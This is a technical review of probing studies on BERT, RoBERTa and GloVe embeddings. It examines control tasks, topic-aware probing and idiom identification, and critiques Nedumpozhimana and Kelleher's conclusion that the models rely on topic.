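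An encrypted letter holds as much information as the original, but a reader without the key cannot use it. Replies to Pimentel and colleagues therefore take into account how hard it is to extract information from the embedding. One way to do this is to measure the length of a code for the labels, as Voita and Titov do. Mutual information limits how much the code can compress the labels, but a short code also requires a rule that the probe can learn easily.

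Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, offered another. They replace the ideal observer with a learner that has seen N labelled examples, and define

information after N examples = expected cost per label without the embedding − expected cost per label with it

The learner forms its predictions from the N examples, while the average is over the true distribution of the data. The data-processing inequality no longer holds for this quantity, so BERT can make a property easier to learn than it is from the raw sentence, even though it gives an ideal observer no new information. The quantity can also be negative. When labelled data were very scarce, the learner overfitted BERT's long vectors and predicted worse than if it had ignored them.

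The awkward result returns with unlimited data if the learner can represent the true relation between embedding and label. A linear probe often cannot, and the measured value then approaches the most that any linear rule could extract. The probe's limits are therefore part of what is being measured. The claim that BERT encodes syntax becomes a claim about how easily a given kind of learner can extract syntax from BERT, compared with some alternative.

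Current advice is closer to Hewitt and Liang's position than to the argument for using the strongest probe. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes unless there is a reason to use a complex one, along with control tasks and repeated runs with different random seeds and data splits. They cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who found that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen explanation of its workings.

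### Random labels, untrained models and random vectors

Pimentel and colleagues also built a test of how much a task depends on context. They replace each BERT vector with one that depends only on the word, and call the information lost in this way the gain:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

where c(R) is the context-free vector. For part-of-speech tagging, the estimate for BERT exceeded that for the context-free control in only five of eleven languages. Most words are unambiguous enough that the word alone gives away the tag, so a high tagging score is largely a fact about the task. For grammatical relations between pairs of words, BERT came out ahead in every language, but by 12% at most.

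Another baseline is an untrained model, which has the same design as the trained network but random weights. Each vector still takes in information from neighbouring words, mixed at random. Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's layers but kept its trained word vectors. On part-of-speech tagging, the word vectors alone scored 91.3%, the randomised network 95.7% and the fully trained first layer 97.8%, so about two thirds of the benefit of context came without training the layers that supply it. The online code separated the three more clearly, at 462,000, 294,000 and 192,000 bits. Random mixing helped much less on labelling phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, where the scores were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%.

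A new random vector for every sentence holds no information about the text, so a probe trained on such vectors should perform at chance, as Klubička and Kelleher's did when they randomized both direction and norm. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher include a random-vector baseline in their topic study. If each word type keeps the same random vector throughout, the vector still identifies the word, and a probe can memorize labels for it.

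| Control | What changes | What the probe can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word type | The labels | Word identity in the trained embeddings |
| Context-free word vectors | The context | The word itself |
| Untrained model | The trained weights | Words and unlearned mixing of their context |
| New random vector for each sentence | The embeddings | Only how common each label is |

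Some of these controls suit only certain tasks. Random labels work for words because words from the training data recur in the test data. Whole sentences rarely recur, so if each sentence were given a random label, any probe would score at chance on new sentences, no matter how much it had memorised.

In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) studied seven models and six languages, using different controls for different tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned random tags to words. Random labels are hard to define for names, which can span several words, so for finding names they compared each model with a copy that had random weights. For classifying news articles by topic, they used an untrained recurrent network as the control.

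Part-of-speech selectivity was low in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo, whose language family had little data in the models' training. Accuracy on news topics stayed roughly level across the layers, except in Luganda, where some layers fell below the untrained baseline. The topic comparison is less clean than the tagging one because the probe received the vector of a special marker for the trained models but an average over words for the untrained network. The gap between them therefore reflects both training and how the single vector was formed.

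### Controls for a named confound

A control is more useful when it targets a specific alternative explanation. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built two controls based on a token's position. They had two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write out their reasoning on 25 tasks. They then copied the internal vector of one reasoning token into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the vector "recovering". They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector alone and tested it on questions absent from its training data.

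Vectors from earlier positions recover the answer more often. A probe could therefore score well by identifying a vector's position in the reasoning and predicting the usual success rate for that position. To measure how well this strategy would score, the researchers trained new probes on two sets of altered labels. In the first, all vectors at the same position share one random label, so the probe has to recognise positions, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes had to recognise words. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among the vectors at each position. If 30 of 100 vectors at position 12 were labelled as recovering, 30 still are, but which 30 is random. Position predicts the shuffled labels exactly as well as the real ones, but the labels are no longer tied to individual vectors.

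The table gives the average AUC over the 25 tasks.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The test with shuffled labels is the most direct response to the objection. A probe using position alone had an AUC only slightly above 0.5, leaving a selectivity of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, measured here in AUC instead of accuracy. Selectivity was positive for every task on both models, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes.

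This control rules out only position as an explanation for the probe's score. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the questions, so the real probe might still gain from recognising the kind of question on which patching tends to succeed. A similar control for topic could shuffle labels among sentences on the same topic. Each topic would keep the same proportion of each label, so the control probe's score would measure how well topic alone predicts the labels.

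## Topic-aware probing: training on one topic and testing on others

In topic-aware probing, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher train a probe on sentences from one topic, then test it on new sentences from that topic and on sentences from other topics. They leave the labels unchanged, whereas shuffling labels within each topic would show how well topic alone predicts them. They described the method in a 2024 preprint and published it in the journal *Natural Language Processing* in 2025.

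Suppose a probe learns to recognise past tense from medical sentences alone. It might learn that "treated" and "examined" go with the label "past", or it might learn a feature that past-tense verbs share across topics. Both rules work on new medical sentences, but only the second works on sentences about football. A large drop in accuracy on unfamiliar topics therefore suggests that the probe relies on the words of its training topic.

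### The procedure

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher apply the following steps to any set of labelled sentences:

1. Sort the sentences into n topics with a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they contain.
2. Find "tail topics", which have fewer than five sentences for some label. Merge two of them at random, or merge the last one with a random larger topic, until none remain.
3. Split each topic into five folds, which are equal parts with the same mix of labels.
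4. Train a probe on four folds of one topic.
5. Score it on the fifth fold of that topic (the seen topic score) and on the matching fold of every other topic (the unseen topic scores).
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every fold and every topic.

With ten topics, this produces 50 probes, 50 seen scores and 450 unseen scores. The gap is the average seen score minus the average unseen score. All scores are AUCs, so guessing would give 0.5.

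Using few topics makes each one cover several subjects, so the change from one to another is mild, while using many leaves each probe with little training data. The bigram shift dataset has 119,998 sentences, so a probe trains on an average of about 19,200 with five topics and about 1,920 with 50. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher therefore run the whole procedure ten times, with 5 to 50 topics in steps of five, and average the results. Every topic counts equally in that average, so the runs with more topics have more weight. Before merging, the ten runs contain 275 topics, 135 of them from the runs with 40, 45 and 50.

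Merging unrelated topics makes the training data more varied, which should shrink the gap. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher therefore conclude that merging cannot explain any gap they find, although it could hide one. Merging was rare in most of the standard tasks. The top constituents task, which has 20 labels, needed the most, with up to eight tail topics merged in a run.

### How latent semantic indexing forms topics

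The topic model is latent semantic indexing (LSI), a method that Deerwester and colleagues introduced in 1990. It starts from a table X with a row for each word and a column for each sentence. Each entry counts how often the word occurs in the sentence, with extra weight for words that few sentences contain. LSI then approximates the table using only k dimensions:

X ≈ U Σ Vᵀ

U holds each word's weight on each dimension, V holds each sentence's weight, and Σ holds the strength of each dimension. This approximation has the smallest squared error of any with k dimensions, which requires giving similar weights to words that occur with the same other words.

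Take five sentences and count only their nouns: "The surgeon saw the patient", "The nurse saw the patient", "The doctor saw the patient", "The striker missed the goal" and "The keeper guarded the goal". With two dimensions and no extra weighting, the noun weights are:

| Noun | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| patient | 0.87 | 0 |
| surgeon, nurse, doctor | 0.29 each | 0 |
| goal | 0 | 0.82 |
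| striker, keeper | 0 | 0.41 each |

A new sentence's position is the sum of its nouns' weights. "The surgeon retired" and "The nurse waited" are both at (0.29, 0). They share no nouns, but "surgeon" and "nurse" both occurred with "patient".

In real text, weights can be negative, and most sentences have some value on many dimensions. Sorting sentences into separate topics therefore requires another rule, such as choosing the dimension with the largest value. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher do not specify which rule they used.

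How they prepare the text also affects what counts as a topic. They reduce each word to its dictionary form, so "approved" and "approves" become the same word, and they join words that often appear side by side, such as "prime minister", into one unit. Apart from these joined pairs, the topic model doesn't use word order. It also receives little information about tense or number, because the endings that mark them have been removed.

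### Do the topics sort the labels?

A topic model could accidentally do the probe's work. In the cookbook example, LSI might put the commands in one topic and the statements in another. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher test for this with the normalised entropy of each label:

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of the label's sentences that fall in topic i, and n is the number of topics. The result is 0 if all the sentences are in one topic and 1 if they are spread evenly across the topics. If 100 past-tense sentences are split 70, 10, 10 and 10 across four topics, the result is 0.68.

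For bigram shift, the average entropy was 0.86 for both labels, and it was similar for the idiom data. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher take this to mean that the labels are spread fairly evenly across topics. That must be roughly true for bigram shift, because swapping two neighbouring words does not change which words a sentence contains. In general, though, high entropy does not guarantee that topics and labels are unrelated. For example, if 100 sentences with label A fall into four topics as 40, 10, 40 and 10, and 100 with label B fall as 10, 40, 10 and 40, both labels have a normalised entropy of 0.86, yet the topic alone predicts the label 80% of the time. Topics of very different sizes would also lower the entropy, even if each contained equal numbers of both labels. Measuring the mix of labels within each topic would be a more direct check. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher report no entropies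 for the other eight standard tasks.

The scoring also limits how the gap can be interpreted, because each AUC compares sentences from a single fold, and all the sentences in a fold belong to one topic. A probe that could identify only the topic of a sentence would score 0.5 on seen and unseen topics alike. The gap therefore measures how well a rule learned from one topic's sentences works on another's. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary probing score gains from differences between topics, which shuffling labels within topics would estimate. The probe in the medical example may do worse on football because its training sentences contained too few verbs, even though it never used medicine as a clue to tense. Comparing it with a probe trained on the same number of sentences from a mixture of topics would help to separate these explanations.

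### Bigram shift as a test of the method

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher began with bigram shift, the task of detecting whether two adjacent words have been swapped, because topic should not help with it. If the method works, the gap should be close to zero. The table shows the AUC on seen topics and the gap for selected layers.

| Layer | BERT, seen | BERT, gap | RoBERTa, seen | RoBERTa, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
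| 0 | 0.533 | 0.012 | 0.742 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.026 | 0.838 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.862 | 0.018 | 0.890 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.898 | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.009 | 0.925 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.945 | 0.009 | 0.936 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 0.935 | 0.009 | 0.939 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.011 | 0.929 | 0.011 |

No gap exceeds 0.026, and most are around 0.01. The upper layers provide the best evidence for the method, because probes there score high on seen topics and nearly as high on unseen ones. BERT's layer 8 loses only 2% of its margin over 0.5 when the topic changes. Layer 1 loses 13%, so what a probe learns there is more closely tied to the words it trained on. GloVe's gap of 0.008 isn't evidence either way, because its seen score is 0.509 and cannot fall much further.

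Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher also infer that GloVe does not encode non-topic signals, because it does no better than random vectors on bigram shift, a task where topic is useless. This does not follow, because averaging word vectors discards word order. GloVe would fail at bigram shift even if every word vector perfectly encoded tense, number and part of speech.

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher use random vectors to check how much the probe can learn by itself. The vectors are unsuitable for this because each sentence gets a new one, so any probe will score near chance on new sentences (0.498 here), however much it can memorise. An untrained copy of BERT would be a better control.

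### What layer 0 might be

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher infer from the near-chance score at BERT's layer 0 that this layer, like GloVe, mainly encodes topic. The strength of that inference depends on whether layer 0 is the output of BERT's first layer or the input vectors. They number the layers from 0 to 11 and write that they took embeddings from each of the 12 layers, which suggests that layer 0 is the first layer's output. However, widely used software for BERT returns the input vectors under index 0, and their description doesn't rule out that they used those.

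Swapping two words does not change the average of BERT's input vectors, because each is the sum of a word vector and a position vector. BERT rescales each sum separately before the first layer, which could leave a faint trace of word order in the average, but if layer 0 is this input, a score near 0.5 is still almost as inevitable as GloVe's. If layer 0 is the output of the first layer, the low score shows that BERT's first round of self-attention adds little information about word order to the average.

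RoBERTa's score of 0.742 at layer 0 seems high for a trace left by rescaling, so it fits better with layer 0 being the output of the first layer. The layers at which BERT's scores peak are weak evidence for the same reading. Jawahar and colleagues count layers from 1 and share nine tasks with Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher. The two studies agree on the best layer for four of those tasks if layer 0 is the first layer's output, and for two if it is the input. The comparison is rough because Jawahar and colleagues used the marker vector, not an average.

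The scores rise steeply from there. BERT's scores peak at layer 8, whereas Lin and colleagues (2019), as cited by Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, found that word-order information in BERT-base declines after the fourth layer. The two results may be compatible, because a model can detect that "you are doing" is an odd sequence after "what" without encoding exactly which word came third.

BERT's best score exceeds RoBERTa's by 0.006, and Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher suggest that BERT encodes more non-topic information in its later layers. That is a lot to infer from such a small difference. The seen scores vary much more across topics, with standard deviations of 0.017 for BERT's best layer and 0.031 for RoBERTa's, and the article gives no confidence intervals.

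### The eight other standard tasks

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher then applied the method to eight more of the ten tasks from Conneau and colleagues, leaving out the word content task. For BERT and RoBERTa, the table gives the layer with the best score on seen topics.

| Task | GloVe, seen | GloVe, gap | BERT layer | BERT, seen | BERT, gap | RoBERTa layer | RoBERTa, seen | RoBERTa, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
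| Object number | 0.860 | 0.072 | 5 | 0.906 | 0.048 | 1 | 0.897 | 0.057 |
| Tense | 0.928 | 0.060 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.035 | 2 | 0.943 | 0.045 |
| Subject number | 0.876 | 0.052 | 6 | 0.922 | 0.035 | 2 | 0.916 | 0.032 |
| Sentence length | 0.866 | 0.039 | 3 | 0.960 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| Top constituents | 0.898 | 0.032 | 5 | 0.942 | 0.022 | 2 | 0.941 | 0.023 |
| Tree depth | 0.695 | 0.028 | 5 | 0.734 | 0.037 | 2 | 0.730 | 0.033 |
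| Coordination inversion | 0.530 | 0.015 | 8 | 0.741 | 0.036 | 8 | 0.751 | 0.031 |
| Odd-word-out | 0.526 | 0.014 | 8 | 0.650 | 0.013 | 9 | 0.665 | 0.012 |

Every embedding scores lower on unseen topics than on seen ones in every task, but the drops are modest. On six of the eight tasks, BERT scores higher on unseen topics than GloVe does on seen topics. On the other two, tense and object number, GloVe's score on seen topics is slightly higher.

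Scores on unseen topics are more useful for judging what BERT adds beyond word choice, because they exclude whatever worked only within the training topic. On unseen topics, BERT beats GloVe by 0.19 on coordination inversion (0.705 against 0.515) and by 0.43 on bigram shift, but by only 0.03 on tree depth and 0.05 on tense. The comparison with averaged fastText vectors showed the same pattern, with no change of topic between training and testing.

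BERT's gaps stay fairly stable from layer to layer, so its scores on seen and unseen topics rise together. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher reasonably attribute the improvement in deeper layers to non-topic information, since whatever those layers add helps the probe about as much on new topics as on old ones. That information could be syntax, as they suggest, but it could also be a clearer record of word forms or of which sense of a word applies.

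BERT's layer 0 scores about as well as GloVe on most tasks. The main exception is sentence length, and Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher suggest that the norms of the sentence vectors may explain the difference. Position vectors, which GloVe lacks, are a more likely cause, since Klubička and Kelleher found almost no information about length in the norm of BERT's vectors. The layer 0 average for a sentence of n word pieces includes the average of the first n position vectors, which depends only on n.

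Across these eight tasks, the gap averages 0.031 for both BERT and RoBERTa, and BERT's is larger on five of them. These results don't support Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's conclusion that RoBERTa relies more on topic than BERT. On idioms, RoBERTa's gap is larger at every layer, so the difference may be specific to that task.

They also conclude that both models rely primarily on topic. This is hard to reconcile with the results on bigram shift and these eight tasks, where BERT's best layers keep 84% to 98% of their margin over 0.5 when the topic changes. They also base the claim on the idiom results and a comparison across tasks, which required quantifying each task's sensitivity to topic.

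### Two measures of topic sensitivity

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher propose two such measures, both based on GloVe:

- GloVe's seen score minus the seen score of random vectors
- GloVe's seen score minus GloVe's unseen score

The first measure assumes that GloVe contains mainly topic information, so anything GloVe adds to random vectors must come from topic. The second measure is GloVe's gap. The two measures correlate at 0.80 across the eight tasks, which Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher take as a sign that both measure the same thing.

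Some of that agreement arises because both measures depend on GloVe's seen score. Random vectors always score about 0.5, so the first measure is almost entirely determined by GloVe's seen score. The second is limited by the same score, because a probe already near 0.5 can drop very little on a new topic. Odd-word-out and coordination inversion therefore get low values on both measures simply because GloVe fails at them. Among the five tasks where GloVe scores above 0.85, the correlation is −0.10. Five tasks are far too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that the overall 0.80 comes mainly from the contrast between tasks GloVe can do and tasks it can't. Adding bigram shift and idioms to the eight tasks lowers the overall correlation to 0.58.

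A probe with a higher seen score can drop further before it reaches chance, so the last two columns divide the gap by the seen score's margin over 0.5, for GloVe and for BERT's best layer. The table omits this share where GloVe is close to chance, because it means little there.

| Task | GloVe minus random | GloVe, gap | GloVe, share lost | BERT, share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object number | 0.345 | 0.072 | 20% | 12% |
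| Tense | 0.414 | 0.060 | 14% | 8% |
| Subject number | 0.365 | 0.052 | 14% | 8% |
| Sentence length | 0.356 | 0.039 | 11% | 5% |
| Top constituents | 0.382 | 0.032 | 8% | 5% |
| Tree depth | 0.190 | 0.028 | 14% | 16% |
| Coordination inversion | 0.028 | 0.015 | – | 15% |
| Odd-word-out | 0.027 | 0.014 | – | 8% |
| Bigram shift | 0.011 | 0.008 | – | 2% |

By the first measure, tense is the most topic-sensitive of these tasks. Yet a GloVe probe trained on one topic still scores 0.867 on the tense of sentences from other topics, and keeps 86% of its margin. The most likely explanation is that GloVe vectors for past-tense forms have something in common regardless of topic. LSI treats "approved" and "approves" as one word, so this cue is not topical by Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's definition of topic. The first measure still counts it as topic, so it is more accurately described as a measure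 of how well the words alone, in any order, can solve a task.

Coordination inversion shows a fault in the second measure. GloVe's gap on this task is among its smallest, which by that measure would make the task nearly independent of topic. But BERT, which can do the task to some extent, has a gap of 0.036, slightly larger than its gaps on tense and subject number. This makes sense because deciding which of two clauses should come first often requires knowing about the events they describe, and a probe trained on stories about one kind of event may not have learned the usual order for another. A task's sensitivity to topic therefore depends on the embedding too, so GloVe's gap is a poor substitute for BERT's.

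### Are topic-insensitive tasks harder?

The article's broadest claim, based on comparing tasks, is that tasks relatively insensitive to topic are also relatively difficult for BERT and RoBERTa. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher correlate each model's best seen score with GloVe's gap and obtain 0.28 for BERT and 0.33 for RoBERTa. Even at face value, these correlations are weak. Based on their squares, differences in topic sensitivity would account for about 8% of the variation in BERT's scores and 11% in RoBERTa's.

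Recalculating from the published scores of the ten tasks, including bigram shift and idioms, gives similar values. The 95% intervals, calculated with the standard Fisher approximation, are very wide.

| Tasks included | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, without bigram shift and idioms | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| All ten tasks | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 95% interval for all ten | −0.39 to 0.79 | −0.34 to 0.81 |

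The results on the ten tasks are compatible with a strong positive relationship, no relationship, or a moderate negative one. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the tasks as independent when nine of the ten draw on the same corpus of books. The small difference between 0.28 and 0.33 does not support the claim that RoBERTa depends more on topic.

Bigram shift is the hardest task to reconcile with the claim. It has the smallest GloVe gap of all ten tasks, and BERT's score on it is the third highest, behind sentence length and tense. The strong correlation in the first row of the table depends on excluding bigram shift and idioms.

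The result also depends on how one measures topic sensitivity. If the measure is the share of its own margin that BERT loses, rather than GloVe's gap, the correlation over the same ten tasks is −0.42, which would mean that tasks that depend more on topic are harder. This figure is no more reliable than the others, because its interval includes zero and dividing by the margin lowers the correlation, just as the low ceiling on GloVe's gap raises the other one.

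The data better fit the narrower claim that a task's difficulty for BERT may depend less on whether it requires information beyond word choice than on what that information is. Three of the ten tasks are nearly impossible with averaged word vectors. Two of these are also hard for BERT (odd-word-out and coordination inversion), but the third is easy (bigram shift). Bigram shift swaps two neighbouring words, which often produces a sequence that is rare in English, and training on masked words would teach a model to detect such irregularities. Coordination inversion swaps two clauses, and detecting that takes more than local word patterns.

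### Other languages and decoder models

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher name two main limits of their study. They tested only English, whose word order is relatively fixed. In a language with freer word order and richer endings, word forms convey more of the grammar, so an averaged baseline might solve more of the "syntactic" tasks. They also tested only encoders, models in which every position can use the words to its left and right. GPT, Llama and most other large language models are decoders, in which each position can use only itself and the words before it.

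The procedure would work for a decoder with little change, since it needs only one vector per sentence. But the choice of vector would matter more, because the first word's vector reflects no other word in the sentence, while the last word's vector can reflect all of them. Averaging all the word vectors would mix vectors with very different amounts of context.

Recent work on newer models tends to examine particular structures rather than transfer between topics. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested seven language models, including versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, in English, Chinese and German. They tested control, the grammatical rule for who performs an unstated action. In "Anna promised Ben to leave", Anna is the one leaving, while in "Anna persuaded Ben to leave", it is Ben. Choosing the nearest noun gives the wrong answer for the first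 sentence. Overall, probes recovered the correct answer at least as well as the models' own output did, and the difference was concentrated in sentences of the first type. Lu and colleagues therefore found more structural information inside these models than appeared in their answers. They did not design the comparison to test whether a probe trained on one topic could recover that information on another.

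## Idiom identification: how much is topic

An idiom can be recognised by its wording or its surroundings, so both structural and topic information can help a probe find one. In idiom token identification, a classifier decides whether an expression such as "blow the whistle" is idiomatic or literal in a given sentence. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher tested ten tasks with topic-aware probing, and scores on this one fell the most when the topic changed. They conclude that BERT and RoBERTa identify idioms primarily by topic. Their results also fit other explanations, partly because sentences on a new topic often contain new expressions.

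### Fixed form and mismatched context

Idioms allow less variation than ordinary phrases. "Spill the beans" loses its idiomatic meaning if the noun changes ("spill the peas"), and "she spilled his beans" is probably about real beans. Fazly, Cook and Stevenson (2009) therefore assumed that each idiom has a usual form, and that literal uses vary more. According to Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's review, a method based on form did better than one based on the surrounding words, although noisy, automatically collected word lists may have hurt the latter's results.

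Feldman and Peng (2013) treated an expression as idiomatic if its literal meaning was far from the topics around it. For example, the literal meaning of "blow the whistle" fits a text about referees or trains, but is out of place in a report about tax fraud.

Form and topic can both fail as cues in the same sentence. One idiomatic example in the dataset begins "The whistle has finally been blown on a controversial battle". The idiom appears in an unusual form, and the battle is over a football complex, a topic that would also fit a literal whistle.

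The two cues also don't correspond neatly to what BERT and GloVe can represent. Averaged GloVe vectors differ slightly between "spilled the beans" and "spilled his beans", so a probe can detect some changes of form without any information about word order. Mismatch is a relation between an expression and its context, so a probe that detected it would be using topic information but could work equally well on texts about fraud, football or cooking. A high score on new topics therefore doesn't rule out reliance on topic.

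### The VNIC dataset

Most of the probing studies use VNIC, a dataset of English verb-noun expressions that Cook, Fazly and Stevenson released in 2008. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher count 2,979 sentences with 53 expressions, while other papers give 2,984 and 56. Removing the sentences that annotators could not classify leaves 2,566, of which 2,016 are idiomatic and 550 literal. That is an average of about 48 sentences per expression, only about ten of them literal.

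The task is general, meaning that one probe handles every expression. The probe receives one vector for the whole sentence and no indication of which words form the expression. The test sentences are new, but their expressions usually also occur in the training data.

Salton, Ross and Kelleher (2016), in *Idiom Token Classification using Sentential Distributed Semantics*, classified expressions as idiomatic or literal using Skip-Thought vectors, which come from a recurrent network trained to predict neighbouring sentences. Their classifiers were competitive with earlier methods, although they used only the sentence that contained the expression.

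*Shapley Idioms* (Nedumpozhimana, Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) then replaced Skip-Thought with BERT, using 28 expressions with a more even mix of labels. On new sentences containing familiar expressions, a probe on BERT's last layer reached an F1 score of 0.90, and the same type of probe on Skip-Thought vectors reached 0.88. On six expressions held out of training, BERT scored 0.85 and Skip-Thought 0.80. These scores are less impressive given that a classifier that always answers "idiomatic" would score about 0.76, because 61% of the test sentences are idiomatic. But BERT's lead was larger on new expressions, so its advantage did not come only from remembering particular phrases.

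### Masking the expression

If the information that identifies an idiom is mostly in the expression, hiding the expression should make idiomatic and literal sentences hard to tell apart. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2021) tested this in *Finding BERT's Idiomatic Key*, using balanced samples of 550 idiomatic and 550 literal sentences. They trained a probe on complete sentences to score idiomatic uses near 1 and literal uses near 0. In the test sentences, they replaced the expression's verb and noun with BERT's [MASK] token. For comparison, they hid two random words outside the expression.

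| Hidden words | Mean score, idiomatic sentences | Mean score, literal sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Verb and noun of the expression | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Two random other words | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Hiding the expression had a larger effect than hiding random words, and the researchers concluded that the information is found primarily within the expression. The expression does carry more information per word than the rest of the sentence. But hiding its main words only reduced the difference between the two kinds of sentence from 0.68 to 0.55. About 80% of the difference remained, so most of the information could be recovered from the rest of the sentence.

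BERT learned to fill in blanks during training, which complicates this result. Given "the auditor [blank] the [blank] on the fraud", BERT may partly reconstruct "blew" and "whistle" from the context. The remaining words might also indicate idiomatic use through their topic or through grammatical clues such as "the" and "on". Masking does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Which expressions make the best training data

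Nedumpozhimana and colleagues also asked which expressions are most useful for training a probe, and whether fixed form or topic explains why. They measured usefulness with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's success among its members. An expression's value is the average improvement in the probe when that expression's sentences are added to training sets built from other expressions.

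Suppose there are only two expressions, A and B. The AUC is 0.50 with no training data, 0.70 with A, 0.60 with B and 0.75 with both. Adding A raises the AUC by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.15 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.175. Adding B raises the AUC by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.05 if it comes after A, so its Shapley value is 0.075.

With 26 expressions, there are about 67 million possible training sets. The researchers instead sampled ten sets for each expression and trained a probe on each set with and without that expression, which required 520 probes. The values ranged from 0.020 for "see stars" to 0.053 for "blow the whistle". They then compared the values with three properties of the expressions:

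- Fixedness had a correlation of 0.20 with usefulness. This measure combines how strongly the verb and noun go together with how far their grammatical patterns differ from those of ordinary verb-noun pairs.
- Topic coverage, meaning how closely the topics of an expression's sentences match those of the whole dataset, had a correlation of 0.34.
- The difference in topic between an expression's idiomatic and literal sentences had a correlation of −0.10.

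The researchers infer that fixed form and topic both contribute, and that topic coverage matters more. The sample is too small to support that ranking. With 26 expressions, the standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.34 runs from −0.06 to 0.64, and the intervals for the other two correlations also include zero. The Shapley values are also noisy because each depends on ten comparisons.

If a probe learned that a mention of fraud signals the idiomatic meaning of "blow the whistle" and a mention of football the literal one, this rule would not help it with "see stars". The Shapley values mostly reflect how well training on one expression prepares a probe for the others (correlation 0.86), so this kind of topic shortcut should add little to them.

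### Seen and unseen topics

Topic-aware probing measures the effect of topic more directly. The table gives Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's AUC scores for GloVe, the first layers they tested, and the best layer of each model. The last column shows how much of the margin over 0.5 remains on unseen topics.

| Embedding | Seen topics | Unseen topics | Gap | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.775 | 0.657 | 0.118 | 57% |
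| BERT, layer 0 | 0.790 | 0.692 | 0.098 | 66% |
| BERT, layer 7 | 0.861 | 0.771 | 0.090 | 75% |
| RoBERTa, layer 0 | 0.814 | 0.681 | 0.133 | 58% |
| RoBERTa, layer 9 | 0.893 | 0.788 | 0.105 | 73% |

Idiom identification transfers less well across topics than the other nine tasks. When the topic changes, BERT's best layer loses a quarter of its margin on idiom identification, compared with between 2% and 16% on the others.

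These scores support two different readings. On seen topics, GloVe's margin is 0.275 and BERT's is 0.361, so GloVe reaches 76% of BERT's margin without any information about word order. If GloVe holds mainly topic information, as Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher assume, most of BERT's success could also come from topic, which would support their conclusion. However, BERT keeps 75% of its margin on unseen topics, where it scores 0.271. This suggests that most of what the probe uses is not specific to the topic it was trained on.

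Both percentages are about three quarters, but they measure different things. The first is the share of BERT's performance that word choice alone can match, and the second is the share that transfers to new topics. Word choice can also transfer, since GloVe itself keeps 57% of its margin. BERT's margin of 0.361 can be split into three parts to show this:

- 0.157, or 44%, is equal to GloVe's margin on unseen topics, so transferable word choice could account for it.
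- 0.114, or 32%, is what BERT adds to GloVe on unseen topics.
- 0.090, or 25%, disappears when the topic changes.

This only describes the scores, because the two probes may succeed on different sentences. It still shows why "primarily topic" is too strong. That claim holds only if the first part counts as topic, but a cue that works on unseen topics could equally be a property of the words, such as whether they refer to physical objects.

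The gains in deeper layers are further evidence against the claim. BERT gains 0.071 on seen topics and 0.080 on unseen ones between layers 0 and 7, and RoBERTa gains 0.079 and 0.108 between layers 0 and 9. The improvement from later layers therefore transfers fully to new topics. RoBERTa's larger gap is also weak evidence of reliance on topic, since its best layer keeps nearly the same share of its margin as BERT's and scores higher on unseen topics.

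The small dataset makes individual scores very noisy. With 50 topics, a test fold has about ten sentences, two of them literal, and the seen scores for random vectors had a standard deviation of 0.12 across topics. Those scores averaged close to 0.5, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. Merging small topics may have reduced the gap, because 93 of the 275 topics in the ten runs were too small to use alone.

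### When a new topic is also a new expression

Sentences containing the same idiomatic expression tend to fall into the same topic, a confound that the standard tasks lack. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher measured this with normalised entropy, which is lower the more the sentences cluster. Entropy was 0.85 for the idiomatic label and 0.81 for the literal label, but averaged only 0.39 for individual expressions. With 25 topics, 0.85 is equivalent to an even spread over about 15 topics, and 0.39 to three or four. Literal uses of an expression cluster slightly more than idiomatic uses (0.36 against 0.41).

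This clustering probably arises because the topic model counts all the words in a sentence, including those of the expression. "Whistle" occurs in every "blow the whistle" sentence and in few others, so the model can easily form a topic around it.

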